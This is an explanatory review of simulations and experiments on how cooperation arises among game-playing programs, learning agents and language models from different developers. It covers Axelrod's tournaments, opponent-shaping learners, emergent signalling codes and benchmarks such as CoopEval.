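In a simulation, researchers decide who meets whom, what each act is worth and how much each player remembers. They can therefore show that particular conditions are enough for cooperation to appear, but not that the agents firms use today meet those conditions. It therefore matters which assumption produced each result and how alike the players were.

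### Axelrod's tournaments

The best-known simulations were tournaments between separately written programs. Around 1980, Robert Axelrod invited academics and members of the public, including readers of computer hobby magazines, to submit programs for a repeated social dilemma. In each round, two programs got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. Every program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the highest average score won. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 63. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won both.

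The code from the first tournament is lost, but Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the surviving programs from the second one running again and repeated the contest 25,000 times (*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, 2025). As in the original, each pair played five games of 63 to 308 rounds, and the programs had no information about when a game would end.

Tit for tat can never outscore its partner, because it defects only after the partner has. In a game of 151 rounds against a constant defector, it gets 150 points and the defector gets 155. But two tit-for-tat players get 453 each, while two constant defectors get 151 each. Losing narrowly to a few defectors does little harm to a program that cooperates with nearly everyone else.

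The other entrants made this easier, since programs in the second tournament cooperated on 75% of their moves on average. Their designers knew the results of the first tournament, and many had written programs to resemble tit for tat or cooperate with it. The programs therefore shared some ideas even though different people wrote them, much as language models from different developers now share some training text.

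Tit for tat came first in 63% of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in Axelrod's original contest, won 31%, so the original contest could have had a different winner with different random numbers. Borufsen's program mostly plays tit for tat, but it has extra rules meant to end mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 moves, it also checks whether its partner seems hostile or random, and defects if so.

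Knight and colleagues then reversed 1% of moves at random in one version and added 209 strategies from a modern software library in another.

| Tournament | Average cooperation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original 63 programs | 75% | Tit for tat usually first |
| Original 63 programs, 1% errors | 65% | Borufsen's program tenth, tit for tat lower |
| 272 programs, no errors | 63% | Borufsen's program sixteenth, the best of the originals |

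With errors, the winner cooperated on 61% of its moves, a little less than the average program, while tit for tat cooperated on 70%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the original entrants, whose rules had no errors and who might otherwise have added ways to recover from them. In the large tournament, automated training produced eleven of the top sixteen programs. They cooperated with other strong programs and exploited weak ones.

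Tit for tat usually won while the original programs still made up most of the field. When Knight and colleagues added between one and four newcomers, in every possible combination, it won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments. Its success therefore depends heavily on which other programs are competing. A haulier that gives its scheduling agent a policy of strict reciprocity can expect good results among other reciprocators, but worse results in a market where mistakes are common or many agents look for weaknesses.

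Automated learning has also rediscovered some of the rules that people wrote by hand. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* describes a strategy that a computer found by trial and error in 20-round games. The strategy forgives a defection in the opening round, offers cooperation after two rounds of mutual defection, and otherwise copies its partner. These rules end a run of mutual defection but would not end the alternating retaliation that a single error can start later in the game.

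### Inferring a partner's motives

Programs like these must be told in advance which move counts as cooperation, but real firms rarely face the same choice twice. A firm might warn another about a bridge one week, then share a forecast or lend pallets the next. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues designed an agent that judges partners by their apparent motives, so it can apply what it has learned from one kind of choice to another.

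The agent, which they call the Bayesian Reciprocator, picks the action that maximises

own payoff + p × partner's payoff,

where p is its current estimate of the probability that the partner follows this same rule. In the donation game it helps if pb is greater than c. With b = 3 and c = 1, that means p above one third. It starts with p at one half, so it helps a stranger.

After each move, the agent updates p according to how likely each type of partner would have been to make that move. Suppose the other possible types are a selfish agent and an unconditional helper, each with an initial probability of one quarter, and agents make the wrong move 2.5% of the time. If a stranger helps on its first move, p rises to about two thirds. If the stranger refuses, p drops below 5% and the agent stops helping. But if the agent had refused first, a fellow reciprocator would have refused in return,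 so the stranger's refusal raises p to about two thirds.

This lets two reciprocators recover from a mistake. Say the haulier's agent refuses by accident, and the wholesaler's agent refuses in return. The haulier's agent still calculates that it is probably dealing with a reciprocator, so it helps on its next turn. That raises the wholesaler's agent's estimate of the chance that its partner is a reciprocator from under 5% to 50%, and it resumes helping too. Two tit-for-tat players would have kept retaliating.

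Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent on randomly generated choices that varied in the number of players, the options and the payoffs. In an evolving population of ten, with benefits averaging five times the costs, reciprocators became the most common type once each pair had at least three interactions. With nine interactions, they outcompeted selfish agents as long as fewer than 30% of actions were errors. They also did better than tit for tat, win-stay-lose-shift and several other strategies in almost every version of the standard repeated dilemma tested.

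The same agent cooperated in one-off meetings if enough of its dealings were public. In these meetings it could tolerate mistaken actions in more than a fifth of cases, but selfish agents took over once observers misperceived 7.5% of what they saw. Misperception does more damage because two observers form different beliefs about a third party while each assumes the other saw the same thing. If agents in a marketplace are meant to rely on reputation, it would therefore help to give them all the same record.

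These reciprocators all started out knowing which types of player might be in the population, and each gave even odds that a stranger was exactly like itself, though the results held at the other odds tested. A separately built agent that was just as fair but followed a different rule would not count as the same type, so a reciprocator would value that agent's welfare only while mistaking it for its own type.

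### Telling partners apart

*Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Morozov and Feigel, 2026) simulates much less sophisticated players, which keep no reputation scores and have no fixed neighbours. It found that high levels of cooperation can still evolve if players merely treat different partners differently.

In the usual evolutionary model, each player has a single probability of cooperating, which it applies to everyone. In Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026), an interview about the study, Morozov gives payoffs of 10 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. When one player cheats the other, the cheater gets 20 and the other player gets −10. These are the payoffs of a donation game with b = 20 and c = 10. A population with fixed probabilities collapses into defection in about 500 generations.

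Morozov and Feigel let the probability of cooperating depend on who the partner is. A group that cooperates only with its own members can then spread among defectors. A model that helps only its own copies can benefit its customers for the same reason.

Cooperation is still not guaranteed. AlphaGalileo's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought*, a summary from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes two simulated populations over 2,000 generations. One switched to almost complete cooperation and stayed there, and the other became selfish. Morozov also describes how a group whose members don't cooperate with each other can spread because everyone else cooperates with them. Once they are the majority, they mostly meet each other, and the population collapses.

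Kinship still seems to play a part in this result, because a successful player's descendants resemble it. A group that favours its own kind therefore looks a lot like Hamilton's green beards, and should be just as vulnerable to impostors. Morozov leaves disguise to future research.

### Why learners end up defecting

The players in most of these simulations follow rules that never change during their lives. AI developers often use reinforcement learning instead. A network tries actions, and an algorithm makes those that led to more reward more likely.

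When two networks learn this way together, both usually learn to defect. At first both act more or less at random. A network whose partner helps half the time, whatever happened before, earns 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 per round by helping and 1.5 by refusing, so both learn to refuse more often. A partner that reciprocated would reward helping, but neither network has learned to reciprocate yet, and both have fewer chances to learn it as they refuse more often.

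*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested learners in a game where players had good reason to keep reciprocating once they began. The payoffs were equivalent to b = 2 and c = 1, and future rewards counted almost as much as present ones, as if each round had a 96% chance of being followed by another. With these payoffs, tit for tat is stable when that chance is above 50%. Yet pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 per round, where constant mutual defection gives −2 and constant mutual cooperation gives −1.

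Foerster and colleagues blamed the way each learner treats its partner as a fixed part of its surroundings. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the numbers that determine how the two agents behave, and V₁ for the first agent's expected reward. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). Their method, LOLA, adjusts θ₁ to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change that the partner's next learning step should produce. The partner learns from how the first agent treats it, so Δθ₂ depends on θ₁. A LOLA agent can therefore find out that returning help will make its partner more helpful later.

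Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 over 50 training runs, which is close to full cooperation. By the researchers' measure, they played tit for tat 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for ordinary learners. An owner would also have a reason to adopt LOLA, because in a separate set of runs it scored better than ordinary learning whichever kind of learner the partner was. With an ordinary learner as partner, a LOLA agent got −1.28 and an ordinary learner got −1.99. With a LOLA agent as partner, the scores were −1.04 and −1.54.

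But LOLA needs access to the parameters of its partner's network, which a competitor would be unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating them from the partner's behaviour, in a game where a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. Agents with access to each other's parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time. Agents that had to estimate the parameters did so about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from collecting coins indiscriminately.

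*COLA* (2022) points out that when two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a successor to LOLA called M-FOS, which influences its partner without explicitly modeling how the partner learns.

### Training against varied partners

Newer work suggests that agents may not need such machinery if they have enough practice with different partners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained networks that can take into account the full history of a 100-round game. Each network played half its games with another learner and half with simple, randomly drawn fixed strategies. It was not told which kind of partner it faced, so it had to work this out from the partner's moves. The networks learned to cooperate with each other.

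Networks ended up defecting when either ingredient was removed. This happened both when they trained only with another learner and when they saw a label identifying their partner at the start of each game. The second result is surprising, since knowing more about a partner might seem to make cooperation easier.

Weis and colleagues explained the cooperation in steps and tested each step separately. Varied partners first make it worthwhile for a network to adapt within a game. Other agents can then exploit this adaptability through extortion, which means rewarding a partner's help just enough to keep it coming. Suppose an agent never helps after a refusal and helps 60% of the time after receiving help. With b = 3 and c = 1, a partner that always helps gets 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8 per round, and one that always refuses gets 0. An adaptable partner therefore learns to help, and the extortionist gets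 3 − 0.6 = 2.4.

A new network trained against a frozen, adaptable one learned to extort it. When two extorting networks were then paired, each one's pressure made the other more helpful, and further training turned this into cooperation. A network that can read its partner's identity from a label has no need to adapt during the game, so the extortion that leads to cooperation never begins.

This setting is more realistic than LOLA's in one respect. A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, but it can adapt to what has happened so far in a conversation, and it has trained on very varied material. Weis and colleagues think foundation models might come to cooperate in the same way. So far the evidence comes from small networks playing one game, with known payoffs and partners of the same design.

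Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, come closer to testing different designs against each other. They used a computer search to find a learning rule, DUOS, that adjusts an agent's behaviour between matches using only the agent's own experience and payoffs. They entered it in tournaments against learning methods from other research groups, including versions of LOLA and M-FOS.

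DUOS had the highest average score in the repeated prisoner's dilemma although it lost six of its eight pairings, for the same reason that tit for tat could win without beating anyone. Its behaviour depended heavily on its partner. When it played an ordinary learner, both began by cooperating about half the time. After 50 matches, the ordinary learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS's behaviour frozen after the first one, the ordinary learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds, so DUOS drew the learner into cooperating by continuing to change its own behaviour.

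DUOS cooperated with copies of itself in 93.4% of rounds, rising to 99.8% by the end. Versions trained separately from different random starting points behaved much the same way. This is encouraging, but the training built in some of this cooperation. In practice games between copies, Lee and colleagues credited each agent with the average of both agents' payoffs, which directly rewards helping the other agent. DUOS agents had no such incentive to help anyone else. If a wholesaler's agent were an ordinary learner and the haulier's used DUOS, there would be a lot of cooperation, but nearly all of it would come from the wholesaler's agent.

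### How two agents can invent a code

Learning agents can also develop signals that no designer gave them. In the simplest model, one agent knows something, another has to act on it, and there are two signals that mean nothing at first. Suppose the haulier's agent sees whether a bridge is open or closed, each with probability one half, and sends either 0 or 1. The wholesaler's agent sees only the signal and chooses the direct route or the detour. Both get a reward if the choice is right. At the start each acts at random, so they succeed half the time.

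Each agent now keeps a tally for every choice, starting at one, and chooses in proportion to the tallies. After a success, both agents add one to the tallies for what they just did. Suppose the bridge is closed and, by chance, the haulier's agent sends 1 and the wholesaler's agent takes the detour. The next time the bridge is closed, the haulier's agent will send 1 with probability 2/3, and the wholesaler's agent will respond to 1 by taking the detour, also with probability 2/3. Their chance of success with a closed bridge is now 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 61%.

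When the bridge is open, the chance of success has fallen to about 42%, because 1 now usually leads to an unnecessary detour. The agents' overall success rate has risen only slightly, to 51%. But with the bridge open, 0 now works half the time and 1 only a third of the time, so the haulier's agent collects more successes with 0, and the wholesaler's agent begins to associate 0 with the direct route. Small accidents like the first lucky success grow into a code in which 1 means "closed" and 0 means "open". If that success had involved a 0 instead, the opposite code would probably have developed.

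Larger simulations have produced richer codes. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) trained populations of agents that could send streams of abstract symbols to help achieve their goals. The agents developed a basic language with a vocabulary and syntax. When they couldn't send symbols, they pointed or guided each other instead.

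This is much harder when the agents want different things. If the haulier's agent earned more whenever the wholesaler took the detour, it would learn to send whichever signal led the wholesaler to take it, and the wholesaler's agent would learn to ignore both signals. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, tested how far this happens in bargaining. Two agents had to agree on how to divide a set of goods, and neither got anything if they failed to agree within ten turns. On each turn they could make a proposal, which had a fixed meaning in the game, and send a message of arbitrary symbols, which carried no penalty and committed them to nothing.

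In experiments by Cao and colleagues, agents that learned only from their own rewards negotiated fairly through their proposals but couldn't use the free messages effectively. Prosocial agents learned to use the messages and found the best way to negotiate. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, reports a similar failure among self-interested agents in more complex social dilemmas. Cao and colleagues also paired one agent with a community of partners that varied in how prosocial they were, and found that being able to identify the partners can help negotiation.

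Unlike most current agents, the agents in these experiments started with meaningless symbols. Two language models can exchange a sentence about a bridge without inventing a code, though groups of them can still form their own conventions. A shared language doesn't remove the conflict of interest, so the wholesaler's agent can understand the sentence and still have good reason not to believe it.

### Mice and networks

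When agents' interests do coincide, they can coordinate just by watching each other, as mice can. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, trained pairs of mice to poke their noses into ports within a short time of each other, rewarding both mice if they succeeded. As the mice improved, they spent more time approaching each other, waiting and interacting before they poked, and they did these things more before successful attempts than before failures.

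The researchers also recorded activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain area involved in social behaviour and decisions. This activity reflected where the partner was, especially when the mouse had to decide whether to go ahead. Mice whose brains represented the partner more strongly cooperated better, and silencing the area made pairs less successful and their timing less precise.

Jiang and colleagues then trained pairs of artificial agents on a similar task in a simulated space. The agents learned to wait when their partner was far away. Information about the partner became more prominent inside their networks, and some artificial neurons began to represent "hold" or "proceed". Disrupting those neurons made the agents worse at cooperating, much as silencing the brain area had done in mice.

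Mice and artificial networks have no common designer, so the resemblance suggests that the task itself favours tracking the partner and waiting for it. But the task is mutualistic, since neither partner could gain by leaving the other to poke alone. The study therefore provides evidence about the skill of timing a joint action, but little about resisting a temptation to defect. Each pair of artificial agents had also trained on the task together.

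### Meeting a stranger

A code that agents learn by training together may work perfectly with one partner and be useless with another, which is a serious limitation for systems built separately. In the bridge example, code A uses 1 for "closed" and code B uses 0. The table shows how often the wholesaler's agent picks the right route.

| | Receiver learned code A | Receiver learned code B |
|---|---|---|
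| Sender learned code A | 100% | 0% |
| Sender learned code B | 0% | 100% |

If half of all pairs develop each of the two codes and their members then meet strangers, the average success rate is 50%, the same as with no communication at all. With five situations and five signals, there are 120 perfect codes, and two agents that have each learned one at random will agree on average about one situation in five. More practice within pairs doesn't help, because each pair only gets better at its own code.

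Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working well with an unfamiliar partner from the first meeting. In the related problem of ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins partners it has never trained with and can adapt to them as it goes.

One remedy, called other-play, is to train agents not to rely on arbitrary labels. Suppose two lorries from different firms have to meet at one of ten depots without exchanging messages. Meeting at any of nine similar depots is worth 10 to each firm, and meeting at the tenth, which has a different layout, is worth 9. A pair that trains together will settle on one of the nine and get 10 each time. Two agents from different pairs will choose the same depot only about one time in nine, for an average of about 1.1. If each agent instead practises with a partner that sees the labels of the nine similar depots shuffled, it learns to go to the tenth, and agents that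 trained separately get 9 every time.

Lee and colleagues built a related idea into DUOS, which gives the same result if the names of the two actions are swapped. Social dilemmas also depend less on convention than codes do, because the payoffs determine which action is cooperative. This may partly explain why DUOS agents from different training runs cooperated so readily.

Differences in learned behavior can be as damaging as differences in code, though. Lee and colleagues also used the game of Chicken, in which two players each get 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. M-FOS and another method, SHAPER, had trained only against ordinary learners, and they went straight. The DUOS agents, which had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, didn't give way to them. DUOS averaged 1.52 per round in the tournament, about half the payoff for mutual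 swerving, even though it had the best score of any entrant when playing against its own copies.

The other main remedy is to learn a partner's habits during play, as the networks of Weis and colleagues did. In the two-signal game, one round with visible results is enough for the wholesaler's agent to discover which code the haulier's agent uses. But if both agents switch codes after every failure, they will keep failing. One has to keep its code while the other switches, or each has to switch only some of the time. If each switches with probability one half after a failure, they have an even chance of matching in each new round, so they need two more rounds on average.

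An agent can work out a partner's habits more easily when they resemble habits it has met before. The fixed strategies that Weis and colleagues used depend only on the previous round, and five numbers describe each one completely. A haulier's agent that meets a new model from another developer has no comparable list of the strategies its partner might use.

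## Experiments with language models in social dilemmas

The networks in those simulations started with no knowledge, so they had to discover reciprocity by trial and error. A language model has already learned about tit for tat, broken promises and customers who take their business elsewhere from its training text. Two models from different developers therefore share many ideas about how to treat a stranger, but this doesn't determine which ideas they act on.

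### One meeting with a stranger

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had six language models from four developers play one another in four social dilemmas, for more than 50,000 decisions in total. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned in writing before each decision. Most pairings therefore involved models from different developers, though every model had the same instruction to maximise its own points.

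The games were:

- A prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 2 points if both help and 1 if both refuse. If only one helps, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. This is the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, plus a point for each player.
- A public goods game for three players. Each can keep a point or put it in a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally.
- A price game. Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 and earn that price if they match. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2. If both charge 5, either can earn 6 by dropping to 4, and the same logic drives both down to 2. (Cooperation here means keeping prices high, which outside the game would be collusion.)
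- A trust game. One player decides whether to invest more with a partner, who decides whether to share the returns.

Scores run from 0, what players earn if everyone defects, to 1, what they earn if everyone cooperates. When the models played each other only once, the average score was 0.072. The newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed only about a fifth of the time.

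### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues then tried four mechanisms, or changes to the game that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player:

- Repetition. The same players meet again and can see each other's recent moves.
- Reputation. Partners change every round, but each player sees its new partner's recent record. A fuller version adds the records of the partner's earlier partners, and of their partners in turn.
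- Mediation. Players can hand their decision to a mediator. If all of them do, it cooperates on everyone's behalf. If only some do, it defects on behalf of those.
- Contracts. Players agree on payments that depend on what each one does. Suppose each must pay 2 points to a partner that helps. In the prisoner's dilemma, helping then earns 2 whatever the partner does, and refusing earns 1.

Their main theorem says that all four can support cooperation among selfish players. If some outcome is better for everyone than the one selfish players would normally reach, there are strategies that produce it and that nobody can gain by abandoning alone. For repetition and reputation, another round must be likely enough. (The guarantee is slightly weaker for the simpler reputation system.)

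In the proof, everyone cooperates under the threat that once somebody defects, everyone will defect from then on. In the experiment, the models played as if each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Cooperating throughout the prisoner's dilemma is then worth 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points on average, while defecting immediately is worth 3 + 4 = 7. The models could see only the last three rounds, but three rounds of punishment are enough to outweigh the gain from defecting, since a defector gains 1 point immediately and then loses about 1.95.

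The theorem doesn't say that players will cooperate, because universal defection is also stable under every mechanism. The table shows what the models did.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Price game | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
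| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts and mediation did best, but both need something outside the game to enforce them. Agents from two firms could arrange such enforcement, and the models showed some skill at this. They wrote the contracts and mediators themselves, voted on the proposals and decided whether to accept the winner, so one good proposal was often enough. Mediation scored lower than contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often refused to delegate to the mediator, even when delegating was the better choice.

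A contract can also move points from one player to another. The version of Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138 under contracts, more than full cooperation would have given it. Claude was sometimes too generous. In the public goods game it averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed, though its results varied widely.

Repeated interaction needs no enforcement, so it is the most relevant mechanism for agents that meet in open environments. It worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game but poorly in the public goods and price games. With three players, withholding a contribution punishes the partner who cooperated as well as the one who defected. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also often defected in the first round of both games, which gave their partners a reason to retaliate.

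### Why reputation worked less well

The models didn't reward a good reputation, although in theory it should be as valuable as a good relationship. They helped partners that had cooperated in the previous round less often than partners with no record. When a partner had defected in the previous round, the models defected 80 to 100% of the time.

Uncertainty about other players appeared in the models' written reasoning for 58% of decisions under the reputation mechanism, far more often than under other mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that free-riding may look safer when partners keep changing, and that a few defectors can undermine cooperation across the whole group. When two players come into conflict, all the others have to judge correctly who was at fault.

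The fuller record contains the information needed to tell a justified refusal from cheating, yet it lowered cooperation. The models may have struggled with so much history. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting the fuller record from three rounds to two raised the score from 0.36 to 0.54. But cooperation also rose when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Some other factor probably affected the results too.

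Written judgements may support cooperation better than raw records. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a donation game in which no two agents met twice. After each meeting, the recipient could send everyone a message about the donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. They proved that such gossip can support cooperation if the game has no fixed end and agents value the next round at least c/b times as much as the present one, where c is what the donor gives up and b is what the recipient gains. Direct reciprocity has the same threshold.

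Without gossip, agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and LLaMA 4 Maverick never helped, and those running on GPT-4o Mini helped 36% of the time. Gossip consistently increased cooperation across the eight models tested. The agents gradually shut out persistent defectors, and they checked what they heard against their own experience, which gave them some protection from false reports. A good-or-bad label could not fully replace the messages, perhaps because an agent can use a message to explain why a refusal was justified. However, every agent had the same software for sending and using gossip, whereas agents from different developers would first need to agree on a channel and take it seriously.

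This work grew partly out of *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), a donation-game study in which each model played only copies of itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues object that the game had a fixed number of rounds. A selfish player would refuse to help in the last round, so it would have nothing to gain by helping in the round before, and so on back to the start. If this objection is right, the cooperation in that study probably came more from trained habit than from a correct calculation of self-interest.

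### When users switch to models that earn more

The last column of the table shows what happens if users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. Tewolde and colleagues gave each model an equal share of the population and ran selection dynamics for 1,000 steps. In one-off games, this removed the little cooperation there was. GPT-4o helped most often and earned the least, so it died out. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the same process brought the population close to full cooperation.

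Selection can favour cooperation because exploiters run out of models to exploit. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned the second most while all six models were equally common, but the second least once the other models' shares had changed. The results for repetition are especially encouraging, since selection raised the score under repetition from 0.587 to 0.992 without outside enforcement. But users could choose only among six models whose behaviour never changed. In a real market, a developer could release a new model that exploits the cooperative ones.

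### Models that write strategies

Other experiments have found that language models lean towards cooperation. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe complete aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, instead of choosing each move. A model from the same developer then turned each description into code. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

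Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompts, and these played matches of 1,000 rounds. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 agents, four with each attitude, in which agents that earned more were more likely to be copied. Aggression took over in 2 to 27% of runs, compared with the third expected if attitude made no difference. Cooperation took over most often for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutrality did for the other two.

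Because the researchers assigned the attitudes, the results are better evidence about which strategies succeed than about which ones a model would choose. The neutral strategies are better evidence of the models' own inclinations. With the standard prompt, neutral strategies from Claude and both Gemini models almost always cooperated with others from the same model, and GPT-5.4 Mini's did so 88% of the time. But each population used strategies from only one model, so the experiment doesn't show how well strategies from different developers cooperate.

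Cooperation also partly withstood a bad start. When eight of the 12 agents were aggressive at the start, aggression took over in 12 to 65% of runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance. Errors that reversed 10% of moves raised the range to 52 to 77%.

Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategies made the aggressive ones more successful. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggressive strategies' share of takeovers in balanced populations rose from 2% to 23%. This rise is less alarming because the rewritten strategies were also less aggressive. They averaged 2.43 points per round against each other, compared with 1 for the originals. Mutual cooperation gives 3 points per round and mutual defection gives 1.

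These findings conflict with *CoopEval* less than they seem to. Its very low scores come from games played only once, and its models scored 0.77 when the prisoner's dilemma was repeated. A match of 1,000 rounds gives players even more reason to cooperate. The prompts also differed. *CoopEval* told every model to maximise its own points, while the strategy studies asked for cooperative strategies a third of the time.

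Writing a strategy may also be easier than playing one. A model that writes a strategy can plan for the whole game, and the code then applies that plan every round. A model that chooses each move has to interpret the history again every round, and models have sometimes failed to notice that an opponent was copying them. None of these studies had the same models both write and play under the same conditions, so it isn't clear how much this matters.

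Group size has a clearer effect. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for games with many players. Some prompts asked for strategies that served the group, and others asked for selfish ones. In a simulated population of 512 users, each user tended to copy the model and attitude of others who were earning more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up worse off.

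One experiment used a public goods game in which the pot doubles. A player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Players could see how many others had cooperated but not who, so they could not reward or punish anyone in particular. Selection helped cooperation in *CoopEval* because repeated partners could respond to each other. An agent sharing a resource with hundreds of anonymous others cannot respond to individuals in this way.

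### Differences between developers

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) covers the same kind of experiment with four models from Chinese developers. This time GPT-5.4 Mini translated every strategy into code, so differences in coding ability could not be mistaken for differences in attitude. In runs that started from balanced populations and used the standard prompt, aggression took over in 1% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, 2% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, 8% for Zhipu's GLM-5.1 and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average was 5%, the same as for the four Western models.

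Aggressive majorities took over in 17% of runs for Kimi and 19% for Qwen, but in 37% for DeepSeek and 45% for GLM. Other results were less robust. Cooperation was the most common winner in six of twelve combinations of model and prompt, but in nine when a different model translated a tenth of the strategies.

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the developer, not the country, determines how cooperative a model is. The evidence against treating Chinese models as one group is good, but testing one model per developer can't show that a developer's models behave alike. Google's two models differed more from each other than any two of the Chinese ones did. Aggression took over in 2% of runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers' rankings also change over time. OpenAI's GPT-4o came last in the 2024 donation-game study, while its GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four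 newer Western models.

### Rivalry between groups

People can become more cooperative when they share a rival. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested whether this also happens with three small language models, each playing only copies of itself. Six agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas as individuals, as two teams that played only against each other, or as two teams whose members played both rivals and team-mates. The table shows the share of cooperative moves.

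| Model | Individuals | Teams, rivals only | Teams, rivals and team-mates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

For Qwen3 and Phi-4, combining rivalry with games inside the team produced the most cooperation, mainly between team-mates. But the agents were also newly instructed to maximise their team's score along with their own. If a team-mate cooperates, cooperating earns the team 6 points and defecting earns it 5. If the team-mate defects, cooperating earns the team 5 points and defecting earns it 2. Cooperating with team-mates is therefore the best way to follow the new instruction, and the rival team may have had little effect.

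Cooperation with unidentified partners also rose, from 27% to 39% for Qwen3 and from 29% to 43% for Phi-4, although an unidentified partner had a two in five chance of being a team-mate. Cogito cooperated most overall but did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so it may have cooperated more by default than by strategy.

### Telling models that they are similar

Models that almost always defect in a game played once often cooperate when told that the other player is similar to them. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models the prisoner's dilemma used in *CoopEval*, along with a score from 0 to 100% for how similar the two players were. Six models never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at high scores, completing the switch somewhere between 60 and 80%. The paper's theory puts the threshold for cooperation at 50% with these payoffs.

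Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini always defected, GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80% and never at higher scores. The models that cooperated usually justified it by their own payoff, using the kind of argument Hofstadter called superrational, and hardly ever mentioned the total benefit to both players.

The researchers then calculated real scores for five of the models, using 150 questions from each of four tests: expert knowledge, moral choices, personality, and decision theory puzzles. They usually counted how often two models gave the same answer, but sometimes they showed one model the other's answers and reasoning and asked it to rate how similar they were. During the game, each model saw only the resulting score.

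The two methods could give very different results. On the scale from universal defection to full cooperation, the models earned just 0.02 when the score measured agreement on the expert questions, but 0.62 when they rated their own similarity using the same test. Scores based on agreement about moral choices gave 0.73. Kundu and colleagues rank the best similarity scores alongside contracts, but they compare one game with an average over four. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, the best result with similarity scores was 0.80, between repetition at 0.77 and mediation at 0.83.

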